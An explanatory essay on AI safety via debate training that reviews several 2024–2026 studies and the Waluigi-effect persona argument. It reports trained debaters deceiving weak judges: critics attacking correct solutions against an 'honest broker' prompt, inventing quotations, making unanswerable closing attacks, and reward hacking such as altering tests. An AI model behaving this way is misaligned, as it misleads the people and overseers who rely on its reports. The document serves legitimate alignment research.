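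The trained model beat the version it started from in 82.5% of matches. Judge accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points during training, a small but statistically significant gain. For comparison, the researchers trained a consultant from the same base model and showed the judge its arguments in three ways. The judge was right 68% of the time when it saw one consultant arguing for one answer, 72% when its separate verdicts on a consultant for each answer were averaged, and 75% when it saw both sets of speeches together. With debate, the judge was right 77% of the time, and its accuracy improved as the models became more skilled, which did not happen with consultancy.

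Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from letting the judge see a case for each answer. Rebuttal seems to have contributed little, since the judge did just as well with one-round debates, in which neither side could respond to the other. Having an opponent during training may have mattered more, because the two kinds of model learned different habits. The debater's speeches came to contain 96% more quoted words. The consultant quoted 70% less, although this figure is noisy, and by the end 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The debater's improvements also worked on a different judge that had no special training, while the consultant's carried over much less well. Both models spent half their time defending wrong answers, so the share of falsehoods in training can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that unsupported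 claims look weak only beside an opponent's quotations.

Rising judge accuracy is a good sign for debate as a way to find the right answer, but the model could still be getting much better at defending wrong ones. Both debaters improve together, so accuracy reflects only the difference between them. The skill formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate. Accuracy of 77% between equals implies an advantage for the truth of about 1.2, and a win rate of 82.5% implies a skill gap of about 1.55. If the trained model defended the wrong answer against its untrained self, the honest side would win σ(1.2 − 1.55), or about 41% of the time, and the falsehood would win about 59%. The estimate for the falsehood is probably too high, because a match in this experiment combined two debates with the sides swapped, which makes the better debater win more reliably. Still, Radhakrishnan reported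 that differences in debater strength seriously affected judge accuracy, so a falsehood probably does win more often when the stronger debater defends it. Arnesen and colleagues didn't test whether the trained model was any less honest outside debates.

### How many of the falsehoods were lies

A model isn't lying when it defends a wrong answer it believes. Before the preference training, Arnesen and colleagues asked their model which of the two answers it would rather defend, and it chose the right one 66% of the time. That is an imperfect test of belief, since the model had learned to argue rather than to answer questions, but it gives a rough idea of how often the model believed the wrong answer.

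The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on questions where the model had chosen the correct answer, and in 65.7% of debates on questions where it had chosen the wrong one. The model chose correctly on 66 of every 100 questions, so the false side won about 12 debates on those 66 and about 12 on the other 34. Roughly half of the winning falsehoods were therefore answers the model preferred.

The proportion of speeches that knowingly defend a false answer should rise as models improve. The model argues both sides of every question, so exactly half of its speeches go against the answer it would have chosen. If the model is right 66% of the time, about 33% of all its speeches defend a false answer that it would not have chosen. If it is always right, this rises to 50%. Assigned-side training therefore involves more knowing deception as debaters become more capable, even if the judge catches most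 of it.

### When the model chooses its side

The calculation changes if the debater picks the answer it defends, because the choice is then part of the response and no longer part of the prompt. Let q be the probability that it picks the right answer, and suppose that its opponent has to take the other one. Using the same win rates, its expected reward is

0.77q + 0.23(1 − q) = 0.23 + 0.54q

When both debaters choose their answers freely, the 54-point gap that canceled out before now pushes q upwards. If a coin toss decides debates in which they agree, picking the right answer raises a debater's chance of winning by 27 percentage points, whichever answer the opponent picks. Once both pick the right answer 95% of the time, 50 of every 1,000 cases they argue are false, and about 12 of those win. With assigned sides, 500 would be false and 115 of those would win.

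However, training moves the choice towards whichever answer wins, which isn't always the true one. Suppose the 77% average comes from a mix of 80% ordinary questions, on which the truth wins 90% of the time, and 20% misleading ones, on which it wins only 25%. If the opponent has to take the other answer, picking the right one raises a model's chance of winning by 80 percentage points on an ordinary question and lowers it by 50 on a misleading one. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart will learn to pick the right answer everywhere, but one that can will learn to pick the wrong answer whenever the judge is likely to believe it.

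Letting a model choose its side therefore replaces many compulsory falsehoods with fewer voluntary ones, and it isn't obvious which is worse. Arguing compulsory falsehoods mainly makes a model better at deceiving, and the model could treat it as a job, as a barrister does. A model seems much more disposed to deceive if it chooses to defend a falsehood because the judge will believe it. Free choice still seems better when the judge is usually right and its mistakes are hard to predict. The proposer-critic debates of Kenton and colleagues (2026) give this choice only to the proposer.

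## What critics learn when they are paid to reject correct answers

In a proposer-critic debate, only the proposer chooses which answer to defend. The critic is rewarded when that answer is rejected, so it has an incentive to argue for a false verdict whenever the proposer is right. This happens more often as training makes the proposer more accurate.

### Counting the false targets

If Bob always attacks Alice's answer, Bob argues for a false verdict whenever Alice is right, so the share of debates in which this happens equals Alice's accuracy. In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2026), Alice solved slightly under two-thirds of the problems at the start and about three-quarters at its best, so that share rose as Alice improved.

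Exactly one debater in each debate is on the wrong side. If half of the training comes from each role, the share of scored turns that argue for a false verdict is

½(1 − p) + ½p = ½

As in an assigned-side debate, one of the two debaters always argues the wrong side, but p, the probability that Alice is right, determines how often it is Bob. At p = 0.5, the two debaters write equally many wrong-side turns. At p = 0.75 Bob writes three-quarters of them, and as p approaches 1 he writes nearly all. Alice's wrong-side turns are mostly mistakes, because she usually gains from being right, while Bob's are attacks on work that a capable model should increasingly be able to recognize as correct.

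As when models are assigned sides, training makes critics less likely to admit that they found no mistake. That admission wins almost no votes, while a made-up mistake may win one or two of the eight even when the critic loses. Only a rule that also rewards critics for agreeing would change this.

However, Bob can sometimes argue for a false verdict without saying anything false. The judge has to rule on Alice's final answer alone, and a correct answer can rest on a step that Alice never justified. Bob can truthfully point out the gap and still lead the judge to the wrong verdict.

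In one of the published transcripts, Bob could have raised either kind of objection. Alice had to find every x for which log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x are consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, and answered 64 and 1/4. For x = 1/4 the terms are −2, 0 and 0, so Bob could fairly have asked whether a sequence with a ratio of zero counts. Instead, Bob accused Alice of mishandling the case where the first term is zero and said that the solution hadn't ruled out other values of x, which it had. The judge worked through the algebra and sided with Alice. So p measures how often Bob has a false target, and the number of false statements depends on how Bob pursues it.

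### A better proposer, with a restricted critic

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, adding Bob's critique raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. When a program scored Alice against the true answers instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%, so Bob's critique closed about 45% of the gap between training on a fallible judge and training on the true answers.

The difference in peaks is small. The researchers estimate a 99.9% chance that debate had the higher peak, but this is too confident because, as they acknowledge, it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The finding that accuracy stayed near its peak is more useful in practice, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

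To track judge hacking, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong solutions. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. As an invented example, suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones scores 0.58. If Alice learns to get everything accepted, the reward rises from 0.80 to 1 and the judge is still right 75% of the time, but the coefficient counts as 0. If Bob learns to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions, so that it accepts only 50 of them and 5 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.41. The coefficient therefore falls when either player hacks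 the judge. In the experiment, it fell steadily when Alice trained alone and stayed stable for much longer when Bob was present.

This worked only because the researchers restricted Bob. In early runs with no limit on critique length, Bob wrote more and more and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues add in their blog post that accuracy collapsed in those runs. They then capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for any excess, while letting Bob reason privately at any length. They think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training without some such restriction. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. The result supports debate with a carefully restricted critic, but competition alone doesn't seem to have been enough to keep the critic useful.

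### The honest broker

In most of the debate runs, Bob's prompt called it an "Honest Broker". The prompt instructed Bob to put the truth before winning and to confirm a correct solution, and it described misleading the judge as a direct failure of the role. In one run, the prompt instead instructed Bob to give the strongest evidence against Alice and never to suggest that the solution was correct.

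Kenton and colleagues found that training led to the same adversarial behaviour under both prompts. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. Sometimes Bob pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or left unjustified, and these objections convinced the judge. At other times Bob quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. These quibbles occasionally won a few votes but rarely a majority. Much of what Bob learned with the standard judge was therefore pedantry more than outright deception.

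Still, the result under the honest prompt is a bad sign. A critic told to attack may be like a barrister doing a job, but one that attacks correct solutions when told to be honest is closer to the programmer in Marks and colleagues' example, who slips insecure code to a client who wanted working code. If training selects characters in the way they describe, training with the honest prompt could produce the worse character, because the same conduct is then a breach of trust. Kenton and colleagues didn't compare the two versions of the model outside debates, so this is only a prediction.

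Reward also overrode the instruction to Alice to give wrong answers, and accuracy still peaked at about the same level as with the ordinary prompt. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, since a model that learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct than one that was only following a prompt. Together, the two results suggest that once training is under way, the reward influences a debater's behavior more than the prompt does, so designers who want an honest critic will probably have to reward honesty.

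### A weaker judge, and bolder lies

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words. Bob then behaved much worse, relying mainly on bluffs. It routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and it used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Nearly all of Bob's valid objections were that Alice had copied something down wrongly.

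The weakened judge was easily swayed, so the critic's bluffs earned reward and training reinforced them. Invented quotations should have been easy to catch, because the judge had the whole solution in front of it. A simple program could have caught many of them, as Radhakrishnan's checker did for quotations from short stories. The model and the rules were the same as before, which suggests that the kind of critic training produces depends heavily on what the judge accepts. This is a problem for debate, because designers want to use it where the judge is much weaker than the debaters.

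Giving Alice a rebuttal as a third turn made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable and brought Alice's accuracy nearly to the level reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. But Bob kept bluffing in much the same way, and Alice's rebuttals also became full of capital letters and accusations.

### Whether the critic could have known better

Bob's attacks on correct solutions would be less troubling if the model could not tell which solutions were correct. Kenton and colleagues ran two relevant experiments in which Alice's solutions came from a fixed model and they trained only Bob, with rewards based on the true answers.

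When Bob was rewarded for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned to do so reasonably well, including on new problems. The model can therefore tell them apart, which suggests it could have avoided many of its attacks on correct solutions in the main experiment. It doesn't show that Bob had worked out whether each solution was correct before attacking it, and nothing in that experiment rewarded it for doing so.

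When Bob instead earned reward for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, progress was slow. Bob now had to defend Alice's correct solutions as well as expose the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too reluctant to change its mind. Persuading this judge of the truth appears to be harder than finding mistakes or exploiting its blind spots, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that honesty is the easiest way to win. Rewarding the critic for correct verdicts also requires ground-truth labels, which don't exist for the tasks where designers want to use debate.

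On new problems, a model trained on the judge's verdicts maintained its rewards better than one trained on true answers, and the gap widened when the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size. They attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one, so a trick that fools the judge on one problem is likely to work on the next. They measured this mainly in Alice, and only across mathematics problems, so it isn't evidence about ordinary conversation. But it suggests that habits of persuasion can generalize more easily than the skills designers want to teach.

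### When the critic speaks last

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which judge hacking got worse during training while the proposer's accuracy rose. Wells and colleagues also had one model, the mid-sized open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, play both roles on competition mathematics. In most runs, the judge was either a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the debater.

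The most revealing version had four turns, with Bob speaking second and last. After about 50 training steps, the weaker judge's verdicts began to agree much less with the truth, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. Bob had learned to call the solution correct in his first critique, then condemn it in harsh, emotive language in his closing speech, when Alice could no longer reply. Radhakrishnan's debaters had used a milder form of this trick, opening by granting that the right answer might look correct. The same trend was slower and weaker with the stronger judge.

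Alice kept improving even as the judge got worse, because the update compares Alice's solutions with one another. Suppose Bob's attacks become so effective that the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Alice loses most debates, but a correct solution still earns 0.2 more than a wrong one on average, so training continues to favour correct solutions. A critic can therefore become quite dishonest without visibly reducing the proposer's accuracy, and a developer who tracks only that accuracy would not notice.

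Each configuration in this experiment was run only once, so the exact curves are weak evidence. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the model had nearly mastered the problems before training began, which they think is why the researchers handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Kenton and colleagues' own debaters had more to learn. The effect of speaking last seems at least as important to measure when comparing the two experiments, because a false claim is safest in a final speech that nobody can answer.

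### Selecting harsh critiques without training them

If a critic that was never trained to win works as well as one that was, designers could get the benefit of criticism without rewarding misleading critiques. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, tested something close to this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). Without changing any weights, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model scored each solution and critique pair.

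They then imitated training by drawing n critiques at random and keeping the one that did the proposer the most damage. If a pool of N critiques is ranked from least to most damaging, the chance of ending up with the one at rank k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, this procedure picks the most damaging critique about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random draw. The researchers applied the same kind of selection to the solutions.

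Adding a critic generally helped, but selecting for harsher critiques added little. A follow-up analysis posted with the study found a large benefit from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques. Arcadia Alignment considers the result for harsher critiques inconclusive because its samples were too noisy to reveal a small benefit.

One of their examples shows how a winning critique can be useful and still contain an error. The problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point in a network, and the proposer had guessed a formula from a single worked example. A weak critique tried several small cases, called each match with the formula accidental, and left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. A stronger one tried two outer points joined to a centre, where the formula gives 6, and the proposer's chance fell to zero. The judge was right to reject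 the formula, but the critique gave the correct value as 4. It is actually 5, because the first step from the centre reaches one outer point and reaching the other takes four more on average.

Kenton and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. In their preliminary experiments, a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than having no critic, and they conclude that training both is essential. Evidence from actual training is probably the better guide, but they give few details of those runs. The prompts at Arcadia Alignment also forbade the critic from conceding, so that study can't show whether the critic would have become less honest without that rule.

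### Persuasion with nobody to object

Other kinds of training besides debate also reward a model for being convincing. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a text, and a simulated audience of twenty people chose between them. Training then reinforced the version most of them preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another model then checked the texts for deception and other harmful content.

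Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, despite instructions in the prompts to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

Training to persuade seems to make these models somewhat more deceptive, but the effect is uneven and mostly small in absolute terms. The largest increase, 189%, was in disinformation in one model's social media posts, which rose from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. For the other model, the same measure fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. A 57% increase in misleading sales pitches meant about 15 pitches in 1,024 instead of 9. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits, misleading pitches and populist messages again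 increased, but disinformation in election messages didn't change on average.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues also studied this with human judges. They trained models on questions about short stories and on programming problems, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which rewards reflect human approval. They asked people to judge answers from before and after training. To separate persuasiveness from correctness, they measured how often people accepted answers to questions that the models got wrong both times. Kenton and colleagues summarize the result as showing that this kind of training can encourage convincing but factually flawed answers.

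In all of these cases, the model had no critic to contradict it. The two sales pitches competed for customers, but neither addressed the other's claims. Alice, trained without Bob, was asked about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. It gave the wrong answer, 128, and added remarks in which an imaginary Bob found no flaws and an imaginary judge praised the logic. The real judge accepted the solution. This behaviour didn't develop when a real critic was present.

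In a two-turn debate, however, nobody answers the critic, so Bob is in much the same position as the seller. That would explain why the same training made Alice's solutions more accurate and Bob's critiques more misleading. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Bob kept bluffing the weakened judge even when Alice had a rebuttal. The weakened judge may have been so easy to fool that bluffing still worked despite the rebuttal.

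### Two lessons for one model

Kenton and colleagues argue that debate helps alignment mainly by not rewarding a model for exploiting mistakes in its supervision. They give the example of a coding agent that gets a higher reward by altering the tests it has to pass. They warn that a model rewarded this way often enough could become generally willing to act as though the ends justify the means.

The same reasoning applies to Bob, whose bluffs also earn reward by exploiting mistakes in supervision. The researchers argue that only Alice's first solution has to be right. That defence is reasonable if Bob's prompt openly asks for an attack, but much weaker for the runs with the honest prompt, where each misleading critique that earned reward went against an explicit instruction.

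In each training experiment, a single model learned to produce both more correct solutions and more misleading critiques. Neither team tested how honest the model was outside debates after training. Wells and colleagues put off measuring honesty because it is harder to define than accuracy, and Kenton and colleagues list reducing deception as a direction for future work. Their results therefore don't show whether the model learned to mislead only when playing Bob or became slightly more likely to mislead anyone.

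## The argument that an honest persona brings its opposite with it

The critics in those experiments learned to mislead a judge. The best-known reason to fear that such a model would also mislead people outside a debate is an argument about personas. Nardo (2023) claimed in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that training a language model to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which Luigi has an evil counterpart called Waluigi. Luigi stands for the well-behaved character that developers want, and Waluigi for a character with the same traits but the opposite values. For an honest assistant, that second character would be a liar with all the assistant's knowledge and fluency.

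The claim is about how easily the opposite persona appears, so it could still hold for a model that lies less often in ordinary use after training.

### A model as a mixture of characters

Nardo starts from the idea that a model trained to predict text learns to imitate whatever might have written that text. At any point, many different characters could be speaking, and the model's prediction is a weighted average of theirs:

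P(next word | text) = Σ wᵢ · Pᵢ(next word | text)

Pᵢ is the probability that character i would say a given word next, and wᵢ is the weight the model gives to that character. As the text goes on, the weights shift towards characters who would have been likely to write it, roughly following Bayes' rule.

In the post's example, a character called Bob agrees that croissants are terrible and that a full English breakfast is the only breakfast for a patriot. This could be a story in which Bob really does hate croissants, or the start of a novel about a breakfast tyranny in which he secretly loves them. Bob would have said the same lines in either story, so the model assigns some probability to each.

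By the same reasoning, praising a character in a prompt has limited effect. A prompt that describes Jane as perfectly honest with an IQ of 9,000 reads like bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make silly mistakes. Adding a claim that the story is true doesn't help much, because the model can treat that claim as fiction too. On this view, telling a debater to be honest works only to the extent that similar descriptions predicted honesty in the training text.

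### Why the opposite might come along

Nardo gives three explanations and regards them as versions of a single one. The simplest is that rules tend to appear where people break them. A country with a law against motorbike gangs, for example, probably has motorbike gangs. A model that has learned this pattern may apply it to new rules, and so treat an instruction never to lie as weak evidence that somebody in the text will lie.

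Another explanation is that stories pair heroes with villains. A reader who knows that Roger and Anita in *101 Dalmatians* are kind, love dogs and want a family can partly predict Cruella de Vil. Debate seems to fit this pattern, since every transcript contains two opponents. However, the pattern may matter less for current models than it did in 2023. One commenter argued that early chatbots borrowed their behaviour from fiction because their training text contained few conversations with helpful AI assistants. With enough such text, a model could learn that assistants are a separate kind of speaker that doesn't follow the rules of drama.

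The explanation that matters most for debate is that traits are complex but their signs are simple. It takes a lot of information to describe what honesty is, and very little to say that a character has the reverse of it. Counting bits puts rough numbers on this. Picking out something with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so choosing one of 4,096 equally likely options takes 12. Suppose that a persona has ten traits, that each takes 12 bits to pick out, and that one further bit gives its sign. These numbers are invented, but they show the structure of the argument:

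| Description | Bits |
|---|---|
| The honest persona, from nothing | 10 × (12 + 1) = 130 |
| Its antipode, from nothing | 130 |
| Its antipode, once the honest persona is in place | at most 10 |

Ten bits are enough to choose separately whether to keep or reverse each of the ten traits. If only honesty changes, specifying which trait to reverse takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. Reversing only honesty is the worrying case in a debater, because a liar who keeps the honest persona's skill and manner is more convincing than one who is villainous in every respect.

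There is some evidence that signs can be simple inside a real network. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that a direction in the internal activity of Qwen2.5 models mediates the broad misbehaviour they acquire from narrow harmful training.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a character's traits take much longer to describe than the sign that reverses them. The length of a description depends on what the reader already knows, and Nardo accepts that the relevant measure is the model's own probabilities. One commenter counted four tokens in a prompt that sets up a conversation with a character called Picard, and five in a prompt for an evil version. The sign is then a fifth or a third of the description, depending on how one counts. "Liar" is also a common word, and a model trained on much of the internet can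 presumably play one already. Training a model to be honest in the everyday sense might therefore give a would-be manipulator very little help.

When a character is unusual, learning it should do more to reduce the training needed for its opposite. A successful debater has to know which quotations will impress a particular judge, how to answer a rebuttal and how much to concede. A model is unlikely to have all of these skills before training, and most of them are useful on both sides. So the debates in which a model defends the truth may teach it many of the traits that a skilled liar would need.

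### Whether the bad character wins in the end

Nardo also made a bolder conjecture, that antipodes are attractors, meaning states that a conversation enters and doesn't leave. An honest character never lies, so a single lie rules it out. No amount of honesty quite rules out the liar, because liars can also say honest things. On this argument, any long enough conversation should end with the model playing the liar. Nardo cites reports from early 2023 that Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile in some conversations and never became friendly again.

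Commenters soon found a mistake in the reasoning. In their example, Luigi always says A, Waluigi says A or B with equal probability, and the model starts with half its weight on each. The chance of B at the first step is ½ × ½ = ¼. If the model says A instead, that is evidence for Luigi, and Waluigi's weight falls to a third. After a second A it falls to a fifth, and after n of them it is

1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

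The chance of B shrinks at each step because each honest reply makes it less likely that there is a liar. The probability of seeing only A for n steps is ½ + ½ · (½)ⁿ, which approaches ½ as n grows. A longer conversation gives the liar more opportunities to reveal itself, but the chance of ever seeing B is only 50%, the weight that Waluigi had at the start.

A further reply partly restores the conjecture. The calculation assumes that the model remembers everything, but a model can read only a limited stretch of text, its context window. If it sees only the last ten outputs, ten A's in a row are the strongest evidence it can have for Luigi, so Waluigi's weight never falls below 1/(1 + 2¹⁰) = 1/1025. Each new step then has about a 1 in 2,050 chance of producing B, so B is certain to appear eventually, with an even chance of appearing within about 1,400 steps. If Waluigi says only B from then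 on, the window always contains a B and Luigi's weight stays at zero.

How much this matters depends on how obvious the liar is. With a window of a thousand steps, the floor in this example is too low to matter in practice, but this Waluigi is easy to detect because it says B half the time. A liar that deceives only once in a hundred replies loses about 1% of its odds with each honest reply, so it would take roughly 690 honest replies to reduce its odds from even to 1 in 1,024. A subtle antipode could therefore remain plausible even in quite a long window.

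Nardo conceded that the original argument was sloppy and that the change to Waluigi isn't inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word forever. Commenters' observations didn't fit an attractor well either. Some found that ChatGPT soon returned to its usual manner after someone had tricked it into a bad answer. Another described a fictional AI that often conquered the world when ChatGPT continued its story, then turned benevolent about half the time. The attractor conjecture probably deserves little weight, but the claim about elicitation doesn't depend on it, because a character can be easy to elicit even if it is also easy to remove.

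### What would strengthen a character that never appears

Nardo raised a more damaging objection, arguing that reinforcement learning from human feedback can't remove a deceptive antipode and may make things worse. For example, a secret croissant lover who knows they are being watched gives the same answers as a sincere croissant hater, so both earn the same approval.

One commenter replied by imagining a character that behaves like Luigi and then suddenly starts ranting about toaster ovens. It would earn good feedback too, until the rant, yet nobody worries that training is strengthening it. If a character never produces text of its own during training, no reward can favour it over Luigi. The commenter asked for an actual causal path by which training would strengthen the deceptive character, and the mixture model makes it easy to see why that is a fair demand. With two characters, a liar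 of weight w and an honest one, the average update to the liar's score is

w(1 − w) · (r_liar − r_honest)

where each r is the average reward for that character's responses. If the two write the same things, they earn the same reward and the update is zero.

Nardo answered by describing a thousand characters, some of which see the others die for misbehaving and become deceptive to survive. The commenter pointed out that the mathematics doesn't work this way, and another added that training adjusts one set of beliefs in small steps rather than selecting survivors from a crowd.

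A weaker version of the argument holds. Suppose a model gives equal weight to Luigi, Waluigi and Bowser, an open villain. Training that eliminates Bowser leaves the other two with half each. Waluigi's share has grown from a third to a half, but that is a gain of only log₂ 1.5, or about 0.6 bits, and Luigi's share has grown by the same amount.

The most concrete mechanism proposed in the comments is a hidden switch. A network might contain some internal quantity that is always positive during training, and good behaviour might depend on it. Training would strengthen that dependence without testing what happens when the quantity turns negative, and the network might then do the exact reverse of the good behaviour. The commenter had checked only parts of this. For instance, a small agent trained on a balancing task became incompetent when an extra input moved far from its usual value. Another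 reader objected that incompetence is very different from skilled misbehaviour.

Debate with shared weights supplies the causal path that the objector asked for. The side prompt regularly tells the network to defend a wrong answer, and training rewards the speeches that persuade. Suppose that on such a prompt the honest character concedes and gets an average reward of 0.02, while the liar argues and gets 0.30. If the liar starts with a weight of 0.2, the update to its score is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.28, or about 0.045, so it gains weight even though it loses most of its debates.

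This rescues the prediction but also changes it. Nardo's antipode is an unintended result of training meant to produce honesty, whereas debate designers reward the false side directly. So someone could reject every claim about stories and signs and still worry about debate training. Those claims add a reason to think that the two halves of the training reinforce each other, because the honest debater and the liar share most of their traits.

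### Elicitation cost in bits

In the mixture model, a character with weight w needs about −log₂ w bits of evidence before it is as likely as not to be the one speaking. A remark provides one bit of evidence for the liar if it is twice as likely when the liar is speaking as when another character is. If debate training raised the liar's weight from 1/1,024 to 1/16 (again invented figures), someone who previously needed ten such remarks to bring the liar out would now need four.

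A liar with a weight of 1/16 should appear unprompted in about one new conversation in sixteen, compared with one in 1,024 before. Any competent tester would notice that, and it would mean the model's disposition had changed as well as how easily the liar can be elicited. For the liar to become easier to elicit without testers noticing, it has to sound just like the honest persona until something cues it. Models can behave this differently with and without a cue. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes one that, without the cue, scores low on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, but scores near the top of the scale when its system prompt contains a made-up word it learned in training.

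### One advocate instead of two characters

The argument so far depends on the debater being an honest character on one side and a liar on the other. But in an assigned-side debate, the two prompts differ only in the answer they name, so a single character, like the barrister mentioned earlier, could follow both. This advocate would aim to defend the assigned answer whether or not it was true.

The advocate is also simpler to learn. To switch between an honest character and a liar, the network has to work out whether its assigned answer is true, which the prompt doesn't reveal. The advocate can skip that step. In the bits calculation, caring about the truth would have a value of zero for the advocate, so reversing its sign would change nothing. The advocate's opposite, if it has one, is someone who refuses to take sides.

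One commenter on Nardo's post argues that language models imitate authors more than characters. An author can write a hero's lines and then a villain's without becoming a different person, and authors are less likely than their characters to turn out to be evil. A debater that writes speeches for both sides could be like such an author.

There is some evidence that debaters track the truth. Radhakrishnan's debater opened with a concession only when it was defending a wrong answer, so it could often tell which side it was on. This doesn't show that the concession was honest, because a good barrister who knows the case is weak will also concede a point early to seem reasonable.

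The two accounts predict different behavior after training. Suppose someone asks a debate-trained model, outside any debate, why the family in the short story is travelling, and adds that they must be missionaries. If the model is an advocate, it might treat this as being assigned a side and start collecting evidence that they are missionaries. If it has an honest persona with a hidden opposite, it would correct the reader, since nothing in the question suggests that a liar is speaking.

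Now suppose the conversation begins with the assistant getting caught in a small lie about something else. If the model is a mixture of characters, that lie is strong evidence that the honest persona's opposite is speaking, so more lies should follow, perhaps along with hostility or other vices. The lie should make much less difference if the model is an advocate, because it still has not been given a case to argue.

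Researchers could also look for a difference in the debate speeches that defend right answers. An honest character would be careful and accurate in these speeches, while an advocate would still exaggerate and quote selectively whenever doing so helped. Comparing them with speeches for wrong answers needs some care, because a debater with a wrong answer has less genuine evidence and may have to stretch it further. The comparison would be fairest on questions where the story supports both answers about equally.

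The advocate seems the more natural reading of assigned-side debates, since the prompt openly asks for one-sided argument. That reading fits proposer-critic debates less well, because the two roles have different jobs, and Kenton and colleagues' critic attacked correct solutions even when its prompt told it to confirm them.

The advocate would also do harm. People constantly reveal to AI models which answer they are hoping for, and a model that treats every such hint as an instruction to argue for that answer would mislead many of them without intending to. To fix this, designers would have to teach the model when to stop arguing a case, and it would be a waste of effort to search for a hidden liar.

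### A formal version of the argument

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, turned the Waluigi effect into theorems. Their paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, also treats a model as a combination of personas, but it combines them by multiplication instead of averaging:

P(o) = (1/Z) · Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

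Here o is an outcome, such as the next word, the weights βᵢ add up to one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that an honest persona lies with probability 0.001, a liar lies with probability 0.5, and the two have equal weight. Averaging their probabilities gives a model that lies about 25% of the time, while multiplying them gives one that lies only about 3% of the time, because a very low probability from either persona pulls the product down. Lee and colleagues prefer multiplication partly because networks usually add up scores in their final layer before converting them to probabilities, and adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities.

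The paper treats each persona as an agent that values an outcome by the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A combination of personas is stable if every persona does at least as well in it as alone. The paper proves that averaging the personas' probabilities can't make any persona better off without making another worse off, but multiplying them can benefit every persona when there are three or more possible outcomes. Small changes to the model preserve this property, so the paper studies training that can change the model only slightly. Developers often impose a similar limit by penalizing a model for moving too far from its starting point.

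#### When strengthening Luigi strengthens Waluigi

The first main result concerns what happens when training raises Luigi's weight under such a limit. Each persona has a profile vᵢ, which records how much more or less it favours each outcome than its own average. Two profiles have a positive overlap, written ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, if the personas tend to favour the same outcomes, and a negative overlap if they are opposed. Let δ be the increase in Luigi's weight, ‖v‖ the strength of Luigi's profile and ε the largest overall change allowed. Leaving out a small remainder, the theorem says that

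(increases in opposed personas) ≥ δ‖v‖² − ε‖v‖ − (decreases in personas that agree with Luigi)

with each increase or decrease multiplied by the size of that persona's overlap with Luigi.

For example, let ‖v‖ be 1, δ be 0.10 and ε be 0.04. Other personas must then offset 0.06 of Luigi's extra influence. If Waluigi has an overlap of −0.5 and supplies the whole offset, its weight must rise by 0.12, and the neutral personas must lose 0.22 in total so that the weights still sum to one. This is the formal Waluigi effect, in which both characters gain weight while the model's behaviour barely changes.

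However, the offset doesn't have to come from Waluigi. Suppose the model also contains a milder Luigi, with the same preferences at six-tenths of the strength. Moving 0.10 of weight from the mild Luigi to the strong one offsets exactly 0.06 and leaves Waluigi's weight unchanged. Lee and colleagues also argue that Waluigi must gain if it is the only opposed persona and none of the others loses weight, but this case can't occur. The weights add up to one, so Luigi and Waluigi can't both gain unless another persona loses. The general inequality still holds, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's: a stronger Luigi needs some counterweight, and Waluigi is one candidate.

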